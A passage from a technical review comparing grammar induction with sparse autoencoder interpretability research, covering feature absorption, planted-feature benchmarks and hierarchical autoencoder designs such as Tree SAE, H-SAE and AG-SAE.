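The word categories had a many-to-one accuracy of 68.0%, compared with 68.2% for the simpler neural grammar. All of these models had 60 word categories, so the comparison is fair. It shows that a grammar's trees can improve without its parts of speech improving. A related model without trees, which treats the sentence as a chain of hidden states, scored 63.2%.

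### When likelihood and linguistic accuracy come apart

Training may produce poor grammars simply because its search fails to find the rules that fit the sentences best. The results of Kim and colleagues partly support this explanation. The grammar with separate rule probabilities fitted even its training sentences much worse than the neural grammar did, and the neural grammar also produced better trees.

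Search is only part of the problem. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which training starts from a grammar estimated from annotated trees and continues on sentences alone. The likelihood rises while the grammar moves well away from the annotated one. They also cite similar observations for part-of-speech taggers, going back to 1994. This is strong evidence because training starts at roughly the right answer and still moves to one that fits the sentences better. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that a plain PCFG is the wrong model of English. If a model cannot express a real pattern, such as which objects go with which verbs, it may use its categories to approximate that pattern.

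The two also diverge between kinds of model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a perplexity of 100 is like choosing among 100 equally likely words at each step. These are results for the best run of each model:

| Model | Perplexity | F1 of its trees | Correct choices on grammaticality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard neural language model | 86.2 | None | 60.9% |
| Neural language model that also yields trees (Ordered Neurons) | 87.2 | 50.0% | 61.6% |
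| Neural PCFG | 252.6 | 52.6% | 49.2% |
| Compound PCFG | 196.3 | 60.1% | 50.7% |

The grammars predict words far worse than the language models, but their trees are closer to the annotators'. Of the two grammars, the one that predicts words better again produces trees closer to the annotators', so likelihood may still be a reasonable guide to tree quality within one family of models.

The last column shows accuracy on a test in which the model has to score "the senators near the assistant are old" above the same sentence with *is*. Both grammars do no better than chance. When Kim and colleagues trained a more flexible neural model on the compound grammar's trees, its accuracy was 70.0%, about the same as that of a model trained on the annotators' trees (70.4%). The compound grammar's trees therefore contained useful structure that the grammar itself couldn't exploit.

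### The reference labels are a choice too

These scores treat the treebank as correct, but its designers made choices that learned categories can reasonably differ from. For example, the grammar of Petrov and colleagues largely separated the prepositions and conjunctions that share the IN tag. This split would not lower many-to-one accuracy, but it would lower V-measure. If half the words in a text are nouns and the other half are IN, with as many prepositions as conjunctions, the split lowers V-measure from 1 to 0.8. Some of the splits that look excessive under the Penn Treebank's 36 tags might count as correct under the Brown Corpus's 87.

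A low score can therefore mean that the categories are bad or that they divide the words in a different but defensible way. We can tell which only by examining the disagreements or scoring against several sets of labels. A very low score more likely means bad categories, because any sensible division of English words should overlap substantially with nouns, verbs and prepositions.

### First letters

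Chanin and colleagues tested autoencoders on a property that leaves little room for dispute, the first letter of a word. They showed Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the model's activity at that word. For each letter, they trained a probe on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. They then picked the latent whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, matched the probe's direction clearly better than the others.

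They scored these latents by F1, treating each one as a detector for its letter. Many-to-one accuracy and V-measure don't transfer directly to a dictionary, because both require every word to belong to exactly one class, but a dictionary usually has dozens of latents active on each word.

No dictionary did as well as the probes. In dictionaries with few active latents, the letter latents were usually right when they were active but missed many words. With more active latents, they missed fewer words but were active on more wrong ones. F1 was highest with about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model's layers and about 50 to 100 in the second half, though the best number varied from letter to letter.

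Some of the words were missed for a harmless reason. One dictionary, for example, had separate latents for capital and lower-case L. To find such cases, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe on the best latent alone, then on the best two, and so on. If an additional latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted the letter as split and treated the latents as a group. They did not count such a split as an error. Even for spelling, then, the reference label is a choice, because "starts with L" and "starts with a capital L" are both reasonable categories.

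### How absorption is measured

To find absorption, Chanin and colleagues look for words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every latent in the letter's group is inactive. On each of these words they estimate how much every active latent contributes to naming the letter. Their measure of success is

```
m = score of the correct letter − average score of the other 25 letters
```

where the scores are the model's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. They count a word as absorbed if switching off one latent lowers *m* by at least 1.0 more than switching off any other, and if that latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the probe is right about 1,000 S words, the S latents miss 120 of them, and 50 of the 120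 pass both tests. The absorption rate is then 5%, although the latents miss 12% of the words.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones for Gemma-2-2B and some they trained themselves on two other language models. The absorption rate was higher in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents than in those with about 16,000, and higher when fewer latents were active. Both results fit the explanation that absorption reduces latent activity, since a large dictionary has more latents for single words and a sparse one benefits more from the reduction. The rate showed no clear pattern across layers.

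The measure probably underestimates absorption. It misses cases where several latents share the general latent's role or where the general latent stays weakly active, as it did in some of the simulations. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma's 26, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer, so changing the original word has little effect. The thresholds of 0.025 and 1.0 come from looking through examples, so the rates are more useful for comparing dictionaries than as absolute figures.

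A more basic limit is that spelling is an unusual subject. *Short* always starts with S, so a latent for that word fits entirely inside the letter category. Few other concepts nest this completely. A text about football usually mentions a team but doesn't have to, and in the simulations even a few exceptions made absorption only partial. First letters are also of little use to a language model in most text. Absorption rates for other concepts could be higher or lower, so someone who wants to rely on a latent for, say, deceptive behaviour can't assume the rate from the letter task applies.

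### Networks trained on artificial grammars

Researchers can also know the right categories in advance by writing a grammar and training a network on its sentences. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) trained a two-layer network on each of three PCFGs: matched brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions with the operator first, and a small fragment of English with only subject-verb-object sentences. The networks learned these languages almost perfectly, and more than 99% of the strings they produced were grammatical. The sparse autoencoders trained on the networks' activations had between 128 and 1,024 latents.

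Menon and colleagues found latents for every part of speech in the English fragment when they used a TopK limit on active latents. In the arithmetic network, one latent was active exactly when one more expression was needed to complete the string, which is good evidence that the network keeps a count. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty consistently failed to produce interpretable latents.

The failure is weaker evidence about L1 penalties than it seems, because these autoencoders had lost most of the information the network needs. Menon and colleagues also replaced the network's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checked how often the output was still grammatical. For English, every version with an L1 penalty averaged about 1% or lower. The TopK autoencoders ranged from less than 1% to 92%, depending only on how the researchers rescaled the inputs and outputs. Such a large effect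 from a technical setting suggests that searches for categories may often fail because the autoencoder was poorly trained.

Finding the right categories was also not enough to control the network. In this grammar only a noun can follow an adjective, so raising the adjective latent should produce more nouns. Menon and colleagues held it at values across its whole range, positive and negative, while the network generated sentences, but neither the mix of parts of speech nor the share of grammatical sentences visibly changed. Holding the counting latent at its maximum also had no effect, and a string that needed four more expressions still got four.

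Menon and colleagues conclude that the latents only correlate with the categories. Alternatively, the network may use the information in a latent but also get it from other latents, so changing one makes little difference. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a high score against known categories is weak evidence about what a latent does in the network.

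To fix this, they added a term to the autoencoder's training loss. It mixes the latents of two words from the same sentence in some proportion, and penalizes the autoencoder if the network's output is not the same mixture of the two original outputs. The adjective latent then worked as expected, as did latents for verbs and adverbs, although pushing the output far from normal made most sentences ungrammatical. But latents for nouns, pronouns and conjunctions no longer appeared. Menon and colleagues suggest that this is because the next word after an adjective depends only on its being an adjective, whereas what can follow a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object. The added term favours categories with simple, direct effects on the output, so the autoencoder misses the distinction between subjects and objects, which the parser builders' first splits were meant to capture.

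### The type of autoencoder decides what it can find

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, used the same English grammar to compare types of autoencoder. They point out that a latent of the usual ReLU type is active only on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a group of inputs at the edge of the data, but not one that has other inputs beyond it in the same direction. In a two-dimensional simulation, such latents reached an F1 of 1 for a group at the edge and at most 0.5 for one nearer the centre.

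The parts of speech seem to pose this problem too. ReLU latents had lower F1 scores than the best alternative, and each part of speech had its best score at a different level of sparsity. TopK autoencoders activate the same number of latents for every word, but some parts of speech vary along more dimensions than others and so need more active latents. Hindupur and colleagues designed an autoencoder in which latents compete to be active according to their distance from the input, and its best latents had an F1 score of 1.

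This clearly shows that the choice of autoencoder affects which categories appear. It is less clear that the new design is better in general, since Hindupur and colleagues built it around the properties they were testing, and they don't claim it is best for every purpose. They also selected the best latents by comparing them with the known parts of speech, which nobody can do when the categories are unknown.

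F1 for single latents penalizes splitting, while many-to-one accuracy does not. Suppose five latents each activate on a separate fifth of the nouns and on nothing else. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so its F1 is only 0.33, but many-to-one accuracy counts all the nouns as correct. A dictionary that divides nouns into sensible subclasses could therefore score poorly on F1 and perfectly on many-to-one accuracy.

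### Features planted in the activity itself

In these studies, researchers know the categories behind the text, but the network might represent the text in some other way. They can avoid this problem by skipping the network and generating its "activity" directly, by adding up chosen directions, so that they know the correct dictionary exactly.

The four-feature simulations of Chanin and colleagues were of this kind. Larger tests have mostly gone badly:

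| Study | Planted features | Dimensions | Average active at once | Latents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 3,200 | TopK recovers 99.9%, three other types almost none |
| Korznikov and colleagues, unequal frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 3,200 | TopK recovers 43%, the others 7% to 9% |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 4,096 | Best average F1 about 0.88 |
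| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 4 to 8 | 256 or 512 | At most 3.6% recovered on average in any setting |

Korznikov and colleagues gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active latents. With unequal frequencies, all four types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered almost only the most frequent features. The merge loss also favours frequent categories. TopK's success at equal frequencies shows that an autoencoder can find the planted dictionary in principle. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this success to TopK's strict limit on active latents for every input, which leaves fewer alternative solutions. With BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch and lets single inputs exceed it, only 3 of the 3,200 features exceeded a cosine similarity of 0.8.

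The features in *SynthSAEBench* are more like what people expect in a language model. They are correlated, they differ in frequency, and some occur only when a more general feature does. Its dictionaries are deliberately too small, on the assumption that real dictionaries are too. A supervised probe trained on the same data had an average F1 of 0.974, so the data contained the information that the autoencoders failed to isolate. Activating more latents raised recall and lowered precision, as in the first-letter task.

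The same benchmark also shows how reconstruction can mislead. Matching pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what is still missing. When the planted directions overlapped more, these autoencoders reconstructed the activity better but recovered the features worse. They seem to lower the error by exploiting accidental overlaps between directions, and these overlaps don't correspond to any feature.

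The two studies disagree about which design is best. Matryoshka autoencoders led in *SynthSAEBench* but were among the three designs that recovered almost nothing in the tests of Korznikov and colleagues. The ranking depends on the artificial data used, and nobody knows which artificial data most resemble a real network. *SynthSAEBench* acknowledges that the number of features and the strength of the correlations had to be guessed. It argues that an autoencoder that fails when every feature is a simple direction is unlikely to work on a real model. This is a reasonable warning, provided the failure occurs under conditions that an actual dictionary might face.

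### Two hundred fits without a full recovery

That condition matters for the most negative result. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tested when autoencoders recover planted features and when they merge them, using an experiment that a research agenda had specified in advance. Some features came in pairs, with one occurring only when the other did. Plascencia varied the share of such pairs, the L1 penalty and the dictionary size, and trained 20 autoencoders from different starting weights in each of ten settings.

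A feature counted as recovered if it had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. None of the 200 autoencoders recovered all 256 features, although they reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly. Across all runs, only 215 of 51,200 possible matches occurred (0.42%), an average of about one feature per autoencoder. The typical feature's closest latent had a similarity of between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting.

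Plascencia ruled out two simple explanations. Doubling the length of training in one setting changed almost nothing. The specified method computes each training step from the whole dataset, which is unusual, so Plascencia also trained 3,300 autoencoders in the ordinary way, on small random batches, and covered all 165 combinations in the original plan. None of these recovered every feature either. (For a third of them this was impossible, because they had only 128 latents.)

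The autoencoders also never merged two features into one latent by the study's definition, even when every feature belonged to a pair. This was unexpected, since the best possible dictionary for a single pair contains such a merged latent, as in the *short* example. The theory of absorption describes which small changes lower the loss once latents are close to the features, but in this experiment training never got them that close.

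This may have happened because so many latents were active at once. On a typical input, between 23% and 48% of them were active, or about 75 to 123 latents in a space with only 64 dimensions. So many directions can rebuild nearly any input, whether or not they match the features. Plascencia counted even extremely weak activity, so these figures may overstate the problem, but the dictionaries were clearly not sparse by the usual standard for language models, where typically fewer than 1% of latents are active. The experiment also used only the basic type of autoencoder with an L1 penalty, and the TopK result of Korznikov and colleagues shows that another type can succeed on planted data. The experiment therefore shows that near-perfect reconstruction can occur with almost no recovery, but it does not estimate how often this happens in practice.

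### Using planted features to test the benchmarks

Researchers can also use planted features to test the usual benchmarks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five types on the *SynthSAEBench* data and added a perfect one and some deliberately damaged ones. Chanin then checked whether SAEBench's measures ranked the autoencoders by how well they recovered the planted features.

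The score for removing unwanted correlations did badly because better autoencoders tended to get lower scores when the test removed many latents. On Gemma-2-2B, the score fell as training progressed when the test removed 500 latents, and for two of the four autoencoders it fell even when the test removed only 10. This weakens some of the evidence that large dictionaries are worse for removing a concept, because Karvonen and colleagues relied on this score. Probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable measure.

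Chanin also repeated each evaluation five times on the same autoencoder to see how much the scores vary by chance. With 10 latents removed, two single scores for removing correlations must differ by about 0.031 for the difference to be credible. The dictionary that Gerasimov and colleagues pooled from many runs had lost only 0.011 on this kind of score, which could easily be noise. Its gain of 0.032 in automated interpretation was twice the threshold for that measure. These thresholds come from a dictionary for a different language model, so they are only a rough guide. Chanin did not test the absorption measure, arguing that it diagnoses one specific fault and was not meant to rate dictionaries overall.

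### Text generated from split categories

None of these tests uses subcategories like those of Petrov and colleagues. The English fragment of Menon and colleagues has plain parts of speech, and planted directions have no grammar. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, built material that would allow a direct comparison. They ran five split-merge cycles on 500,000 sentences from novels, which a parser had annotated. The cycles turned 96 categories into 718, in a grammar with about 2.5 million rules. They generated 7.5 million sentences from this grammar, trained small language models on them, and released the grammar, the text and the models.

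Their own purpose was to compare each model's predictions with the true probabilities, which nobody can do for natural text. The generated text has similar word frequencies to the original, though its sentences tend to be shorter. Its short word sequences are closer to the original's than those from an unsplit grammar.

One could test whether latents recover subcategories using text generated by the grammar, which assigns every word a subcategory, such as one for subject pronouns. One would run a trained model on the text, train an autoencoder on the model's activations, and match latents to subcategories by F1. A probe trained on the same activations would show whether the model represents a subcategory at all. If the probe succeeds but no latent matches the subcategory, the problem is in the dictionary.

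However, the subcategory that produced a word isn't always a fair target, because the same sentence can arise in several ways. The best guess uses each subcategory's probability given the sentence, calculated from inside and outside probabilities as in grammar training, but over all possible trees. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 for two subcategories, the best guess is right only 70% of the time, and a latent can do no better. For a model that reads from left to right, the calculation should include only the words up to that point, because the model hasn't seen the rest.

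The test would also need a control, since many subcategories are nearly lists of words. A latent for months could match a subcategory of months even in a network with random weights, where latents often respond to single words. The informative cases are words that belong to several subcategories, such as *it*, for which the grammar of Petrov and colleagues has separate subject and object subcategories. A latent that is active on *it* only as an object would have to depend on the rest of the sentence.

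## Tests of parent and child structure

When a program trains a grammar by repeatedly splitting subcategories in two, it can record the parent of each new subcategory, so researchers can trace any final subcategory back to its treebank label. An ordinary dictionary has no such record. If a latent for weekdays is a narrower version of a latent for time expressions, researchers have to infer this from how the two behave, or build the relation into the autoencoder.

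### The determiner tag

Petrov and colleagues show how the determiner tag divided over three rounds. These are the three most probable words at each stage, with their percentages:

```
the 50, a 24, The 8
├─ that 15, this 14, some 11
│  ├─ this 39, that 28, That 11
│  │  ├─ this 52, that 36, another 4
│  │  └─ That 38, This 34, each 7
│  └─ some 20, all 19, those 12
│     ├─ some 37, all 29, those 14
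│     └─ these 27, both 21, Some 15
└─ the 54, a 25, The 9
   ├─ the 80, The 15, a 1
   │  ├─ the 96, a 1, The 1
   │  └─ The 93, A 2, No 1
   └─ a 61, the 19, an 10
      └─ a 75, an 12, the 3
```

In their reading, the first round separates demonstratives (*this*, *that*) from other determiners. The second separates quantifiers (*some*, *all*) from the demonstratives, and definite articles from indefinite ones.

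This reading is plausible, but *these* and *those* are demonstratives and are grouped with the quantifiers. The words on the demonstrative side, including *another* and *each*, go with singular nouns, while *some*, *all*, *both*, *these* and *those* mostly go with plurals. "Singular and plural" would describe the split at least as well. The tree shows how the words were divided, but readers have to infer what distinguishes the two groups.

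Subcategories can also change after they form, because retraining adjusts all of them, not only the newest pairs. The subcategory for indefinite articles has a single descendant in the third round, but its share of *the* falls from 19% to 3%. *Improved Inference for Unlexicalized Parsing* (Petrov and Klein, 2007) confirms that the meanings of subcategories "can and do drift" between rounds. An ancestor may therefore have covered somewhat different words from its final descendants.

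### Parsing with coarse grammars first

Petrov and Klein used the family tree to make parsing faster. Their final grammar had 1,140 symbols and about 531,000 rules, and trying every rule on every stretch of a sentence took a long time. Their parser instead starts with a grammar that has only one category for all phrases, then moves to the unsplit treebank categories, and then to the grammar from each round of splitting in turn.

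After each pass, the parser calculates how probable each category is for each stretch of words and discards the improbable ones. The next pass checks only subcategories of the categories that remain. If a noun phrase is very unlikely to cover words 3 to 7, the parser skips all the noun phrase subcategories there.

Because of the drift, Petrov and Klein did not need the coarse grammars to match the ones learned during training. They recalculated them from the final grammar by pooling each ancestor's current descendants. Suppose NP-1 and NP-2 have the same ancestor. In an average tree generated by the final grammar, NP-1 occurs 1.2 times and becomes a pronoun half of the time, while NP-2 occurs 0.8 times and becomes a pronoun 5% of the time. The ancestor's probability of becoming a pronoun is then

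```
(1.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) / (1.2 + 0.8) = 0.32
```

The program finds how often each subcategory occurs by starting from the top of the tree and repeatedly applying the rule probabilities. About 25 repetitions were enough, and they took a few seconds.

These are the times for parsing 1,578 development sentences with the final grammar:

| Method | Minutes |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 1,612 |
| Pruning with the unsplit grammar only | 111 |
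| Pruning with every level | 20 |
| Pruning with every level, stricter thresholds | 11 |

Pruning with every level left F1 at 91.2%, and stricter thresholds lowered it only to 91.1%. The drop from 111 minutes to 20 is good practical evidence that the intermediate levels are useful. When a coarse subcategory is improbable in one place, its descendants are reliably improbable there too.

Staged parsing requires the descendants of each coarse subcategory to behave alike, but the coarse subcategories don't have to mean anything to a linguist. A useful control would be to group the final subcategories of each treebank label at random and measure how much slower the parser becomes. Petrov (2009), in *Coarse-to-Fine Natural Language Processing*, presents staged training and staged parsing as applications of one idea, a sequence of models in which each refines the one before.

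### Inferring parents from activity

In dictionaries, researchers usually look for parents with some version of activation coverage. A latent counts as the parent of another if it is active on nearly all the inputs where the other is active:

```
coverage = (inputs where both are active) / (inputs where the child is active)
```

In a grammar, if the parent is the pooled category, its coverage is 100% by construction, because every NP-3 is also an instance of the category it descends from. In a dictionary, absorption can hide a real parent. For example, if the latent for words starting with S is inactive on *short*, its coverage of a latent for *short* is zero.

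Coverage can also wrongly identify a latent as a parent. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, give two examples from dictionaries for GPT-2 small. In one, a latent was active on about 20% of words and word fragments, but they could not identify a meaning for it. By this measure, it was a parent of most of the narrower latents they could interpret, because it had perfect coverage of them.

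In the other example, the supposed parent mainly responded to time expressions, such as weekdays, *today* and *morning*. It had three children according to the coverage measure. Two responded to more specific time expressions, but the third responded to the names of political parties, such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The third counted as a child because the time latent was weakly active on those words, and coverage includes any activity above zero.

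Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a probe to recognize the inputs on which the child is active and treat the probe's direction as the child's true concept. The parent and the child both have to point towards it:

```
score = min( d* · d_child,  d* · d_parent )
```

Here *d\** is the probe's direction, and the other two are the latents' decoder directions. The two time-related children scored high with their parent, and the political latent scored much lower.

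The new reconstruction condition requires the parent to be relevant, but coverage is still needed to ensure that the parent is general enough. For example, the probe for a latent that responds to "Monday" was more similar to a latent for number prefixes, active on "Mon" and "Poly", than to the time latent. Direction alone would have made the "Monday" latent a child of the prefix latent.

### Building a tree into the dictionary

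Cao and colleagues also designed Tree SAE, an autoencoder that assigns parents during training. It arranges its latents in layers, and each latent has either a parent in an earlier layer or none. Tree SAE sets a child's activity to zero whenever its parent is inactive, which guarantees coverage.

To encourage relevance, the training loss adds up the errors from using the first layer alone, the first two layers together, and so on. Suppose a parent and a child have perpendicular directions, and their cosine similarities to the child's concept are *s*ₚ and *s*꜀. For a concept of length 1, the two losses are

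```
ordinary loss     1 − sₚ² − s꜀²
layered loss      (1 − sₚ²) + (1 − sₚ² − s꜀²)
```

If the child matches the concept exactly and the parent is unrelated, the ordinary loss is already 0, so improving the parent cannot reduce it. The layered loss is 1 in this case, and it falls to 0.5 if both latents are equally close to the concept, with a similarity of 0.71 each.

But it falls to 0 if the parent takes over the child's concept and leaves the child with nothing to represent, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge. A parent with several different children can't match all their concepts at once, which probably prevents this in many cases. The proof covers only one parent and one child.

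Tree SAE also allocates children among parents according to reconstruction error. For each parent, it adds up the error over the inputs where that parent is active. It then assigns children one at a time, each to the parent with the largest total error per child, counting the new one. With total errors of 100, 45 and 10 and five children to place, the first parent gets four, the second gets one and the third gets none. Only latents that have been inactive for more than 10 million words and word fragments are moved, every 3,000 training steps at first and less often later.

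Tree SAE's way of allocating children resembles adaptive splitting in grammars, where categories that gain more from splitting end up with more subcategories. But the grammar program first tries each split and then measures how much would be lost by removing it. Tree SAE allocates children by the remaining error, whether or not another child could reduce it. A latent that is active very often will accumulate a large total error even if its inputs have nothing in common, so the method could give many children to the kind of parent for which coverage was misleading.

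A new grammar subcategory starts as a copy of its parent with a little noise added, while a reassigned latent was previously unused and inherits no meaning from its new parent.

Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from each dictionary and checked whether parent and child were both among the five latents closest to the child's probe. Substantially more pairs passed in Tree SAE than in the other designs. Tree SAE's training loss favours this kind of alignment, so the comparison shows that the design works as intended, but it is weaker evidence that the pairs make sense to people. Some of its pairs still failed, and it had more permanently inactive latents than the other designs.

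### Three other designs

A Matryoshka autoencoder has no explicit tree, but each of its nested sets of latents must reconstruct the input by itself, which encourages general latents to stay active.

In the *short* example, the activity is *w*₁ + *w*₂, where *w*₁ stands for "starts with S" and *w*₂ for the word itself. Suppose the smallest set contains only the S latent. If that latent is active on *short*, the set's squared error is 1, because *w*₂ is missing. If it stays inactive, the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the set's error, a penalty that an ordinary autoencoder doesn't have.

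Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time, can use a general latent for the shared part of an input and then a specific latent for some of the remainder.

H-SAE goes furthest in imposing a hierarchy. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, start from earlier findings that language models represent a specific concept as a general one plus a refinement, so that "corgi" is "dog" plus what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. In H-SAE, each top-level latent has a small autoencoder of its own, which runs only when that latent is active. It works in a space of a few dimensions and activates just one of its 16 or 64 sublatents:

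```
reconstruction = sum over active top-level latents of
                 (activity × direction + output of the latent's own small autoencoder)
```

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activation vectors that Gemma 2-2B produced on Wikipedia articles in many languages. Reconstruction improved considerably with little extra computation, and absorption on the first-letter task fell. The latents also depended less on language. For the same sentence in English and French, the two sets of eight most active latents differed by an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary autoencoder.

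The evidence for the hierarchy itself consists of examples. One top-level latent for marriage has sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage, and one for question words has sublatents for *what*, *where* and *who*. These are convincing as examples, but they don't show how many of the top-level latents have such sensible sublatents.

### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, measured this more systematically, using images instead of text. They ask for the following, with tennis as the parent and a tennis racket as the child:

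- Each latent should stand for something people can understand.
- The child should be more specific than the parent.
- Children of the same parent should resemble each other.
- When the racket latent is active, the tennis latent should be too.
- When both are active, the tennis latent should usually be at least as strong.
- When the tennis latent is active, at least one of its children often should be.
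- The strength of the tennis latent should rise with that of its children.

The fourth requirement is activation coverage. For the second requirement, Grandien and colleagues measure how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other, assuming that a more specific latent responds to more similar images. They checked this on ImageNet, whose image categories people have arranged in a hierarchy, and the child category scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs.

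They trained six types of autoencoder on the internal activity of three models that process images. Only H-SAE supplies its own hierarchy. For the others, they linked two latents when coverage, weighted by the strength of the child's activity, reached 90%, and then removed redundant links and some noisy latents. These are the average results over three training runs for CLIP, a model trained on images with captions:

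| Autoencoder | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE (sparsity penalties that differ between groups of latents) | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested limits on active latents | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

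Most of these hierarchies have only two levels. The exception is the Matryoshka design that has to reconstruct an image from its 64 most active latents, then from 128, and so on. Some of its extra depth comes from near-duplicates. About 1,700 of its latents, mostly at the lower levels, overlapped with their closest sibling on more than half of the images where either was active.

Matching pursuit showed no hierarchy under this method, although it reconstructed the activity best. After one latent has accounted for part of an image, a similar latent is less likely to become active, so parents and children are rarely active together. A method based on joint activity may therefore be unsuitable for this design. Grandien and colleagues obtained a hierarchy with a different similarity measure, but its children were almost never more specific than their parents.

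### Soft absorption

A parent can remain active but weaken as its child becomes more active. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. They found it by correlating the parent's activity with that of its most active child, using only images on which at least one child was active. The average correlation was positive for every type of autoencoder with a hierarchy, but every type also had many families with a negative correlation. Chanin and colleagues found similar partial absorption in their simulations.

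Coverage alone can't detect this, because it counts a parent with an activity of 0.01 the same as one with an activity of 10. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the parent as a detector.

A parent latent that is weaker than its child isn't always a fault, though. In one hierarchy, a latent for eggs was below one for chickens, and a model's confidence that an image shows an egg may reasonably be higher than its confidence that the egg came from a chicken. Grandien and colleagues therefore apply the strength requirements on average, not to every image.

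### An imposed hierarchy without an order of meaning

H-SAE did badly in these tests, despite its guaranteed structure. Its children were active at the right times but were almost never more specific than their parents. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either. The images that most activated one of those children had nothing obvious in common. Grandien and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the children, many of which don't represent anything coherent.

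This differs sharply from the examples of Muchane and colleagues. Images may be less suitable than text, but the autoencoders also differ in size. Grandien and colleagues used 361 top-level latents with 32 active at a time, so the average latent was active on about 9% of images. The H-SAEs behind several of Muchane and colleagues' examples also had 32 active at a time, but out of about 16,000, so the average latent was active only 0.2% of the time. A small autoencoder with 16 sublatents has a much harder task when it must refine 9% of all images. The result shows that constraining when a child is active doesn't ensure that the child refines its parent. Given the differences between the two setups, it doesn't show that H-SAE fails on language models.

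Some of the hierarchies that Grandien and colleagues inferred were sensible, such as chickens divided into roosters, hens and eggs. The order of others depended on the model. One parent in the CLIP dictionary covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, apparently because captions use the word *pool* for all of them. This may accurately describe how CLIP groups images, although few people would put billiards and ponds in the same category.

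### Comparing real families with random ones

Zhang and colleagues compared dictionaries with the hierarchy of word meanings in WordNet, an English database that records, for example, that apples and pears are kinds of fruit. By their formula, one general latent gives a lower total loss than several specific ones when the sparsity penalty exceeds α² × *k* / (*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of family members active at once and α is the size of each member's own part. They use "absorption" to mean the switch to a general latent, which is the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues mean by the word, so a design can reduce one kind of absorption without reducing the other.

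For each WordNet family, Zhang and colleagues measured how well latent directions in a Pythia-160M dictionary matched the family's shared direction, then subtracted the average match for its individual members. This difference should be smaller for families with a higher predicted threshold, because a general latent is less efficient for them. The correlation between threshold and difference was −0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11.

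They then held the method fixed and tested it on families they had not used before, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. As a control, they made 500 random versions in which each family's members were replaced with members of other families. None gave a correlation as strong, which shows that the result depends on real families and not just on their size.

The result is still weak evidence for the formula itself. The calculation replaces the number of active members with the size of the family. In the families first selected, which had 4 to 10 members, *k*/(*k* − 1) varies only from 1.33 to 1.11, and the correlations also control for family size. This is therefore mostly a test of whether families whose members differ more have less of a shared direction in the dictionary.

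Zhang and colleagues had also preregistered a different test, based on which latent was most active for each word, and it failed. They needed a correlation of −0.6 or lower and got +0.41, which they traced to family size. They developed the successful measure afterwards, and it calculates the shared direction in each layer differently. The unused families guard against a lucky choice of measure, but all the evidence comes from one small language model and one set of dictionaries.

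Adding a family's shared direction to the model's activity made the parent category's name more likely, raising its raw score by 0.052. Random directions had almost no effect. But adding a member's direction raised the score by the same amount, so the experiment doesn't distinguish the parent from the child.

### Latents with several parents

In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) consider trees too restrictive because they allow each child only one parent. Their autoencoder, AG-SAE, can give a latent no parent, one parent or several. It compares sets of parents because two candidates can each look like a good parent when one just repeats the other. It also requires the child to improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents provide. The resulting graph then guides further training, and the program works out all the parents again.

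In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, about 65% of the latents had neither parents nor children. Of those with a parent, 24% had more than one. The main example is a latent that responds to references to appellants, the people who bring an appeal in court. Its three parents respond to appellate language, to the words *appeal* and *appellant*, and to parties in a lawsuit. All three were active in 442 of the 484 places where the child was active. Together they scored 0.55 on a measure of how well the parents account for the child's contribution, compared with 0.25 for the best single parent.

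The child was also active in 442 of the 448 places where all three parents were, so it is almost exactly their overlap. A sparsity penalty favours latents for overlaps, such as French writing about football, even when they add no information. This child did add something, reducing the reconstruction error by about 6% of the total to be explained. One could still reasonably describe it as a convenient combination of three concepts rather than a refinement of them.

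Shen and colleagues also planted 24 features in artificial data: eight with no parent, eight with one and eight with two. AG-SAE recovered every feature and every set of parents. An ordinary autoencoder also recovered all 24 features, but it cannot represent the relations between them. A dictionary can therefore contain the right latents without showing how they are organized.

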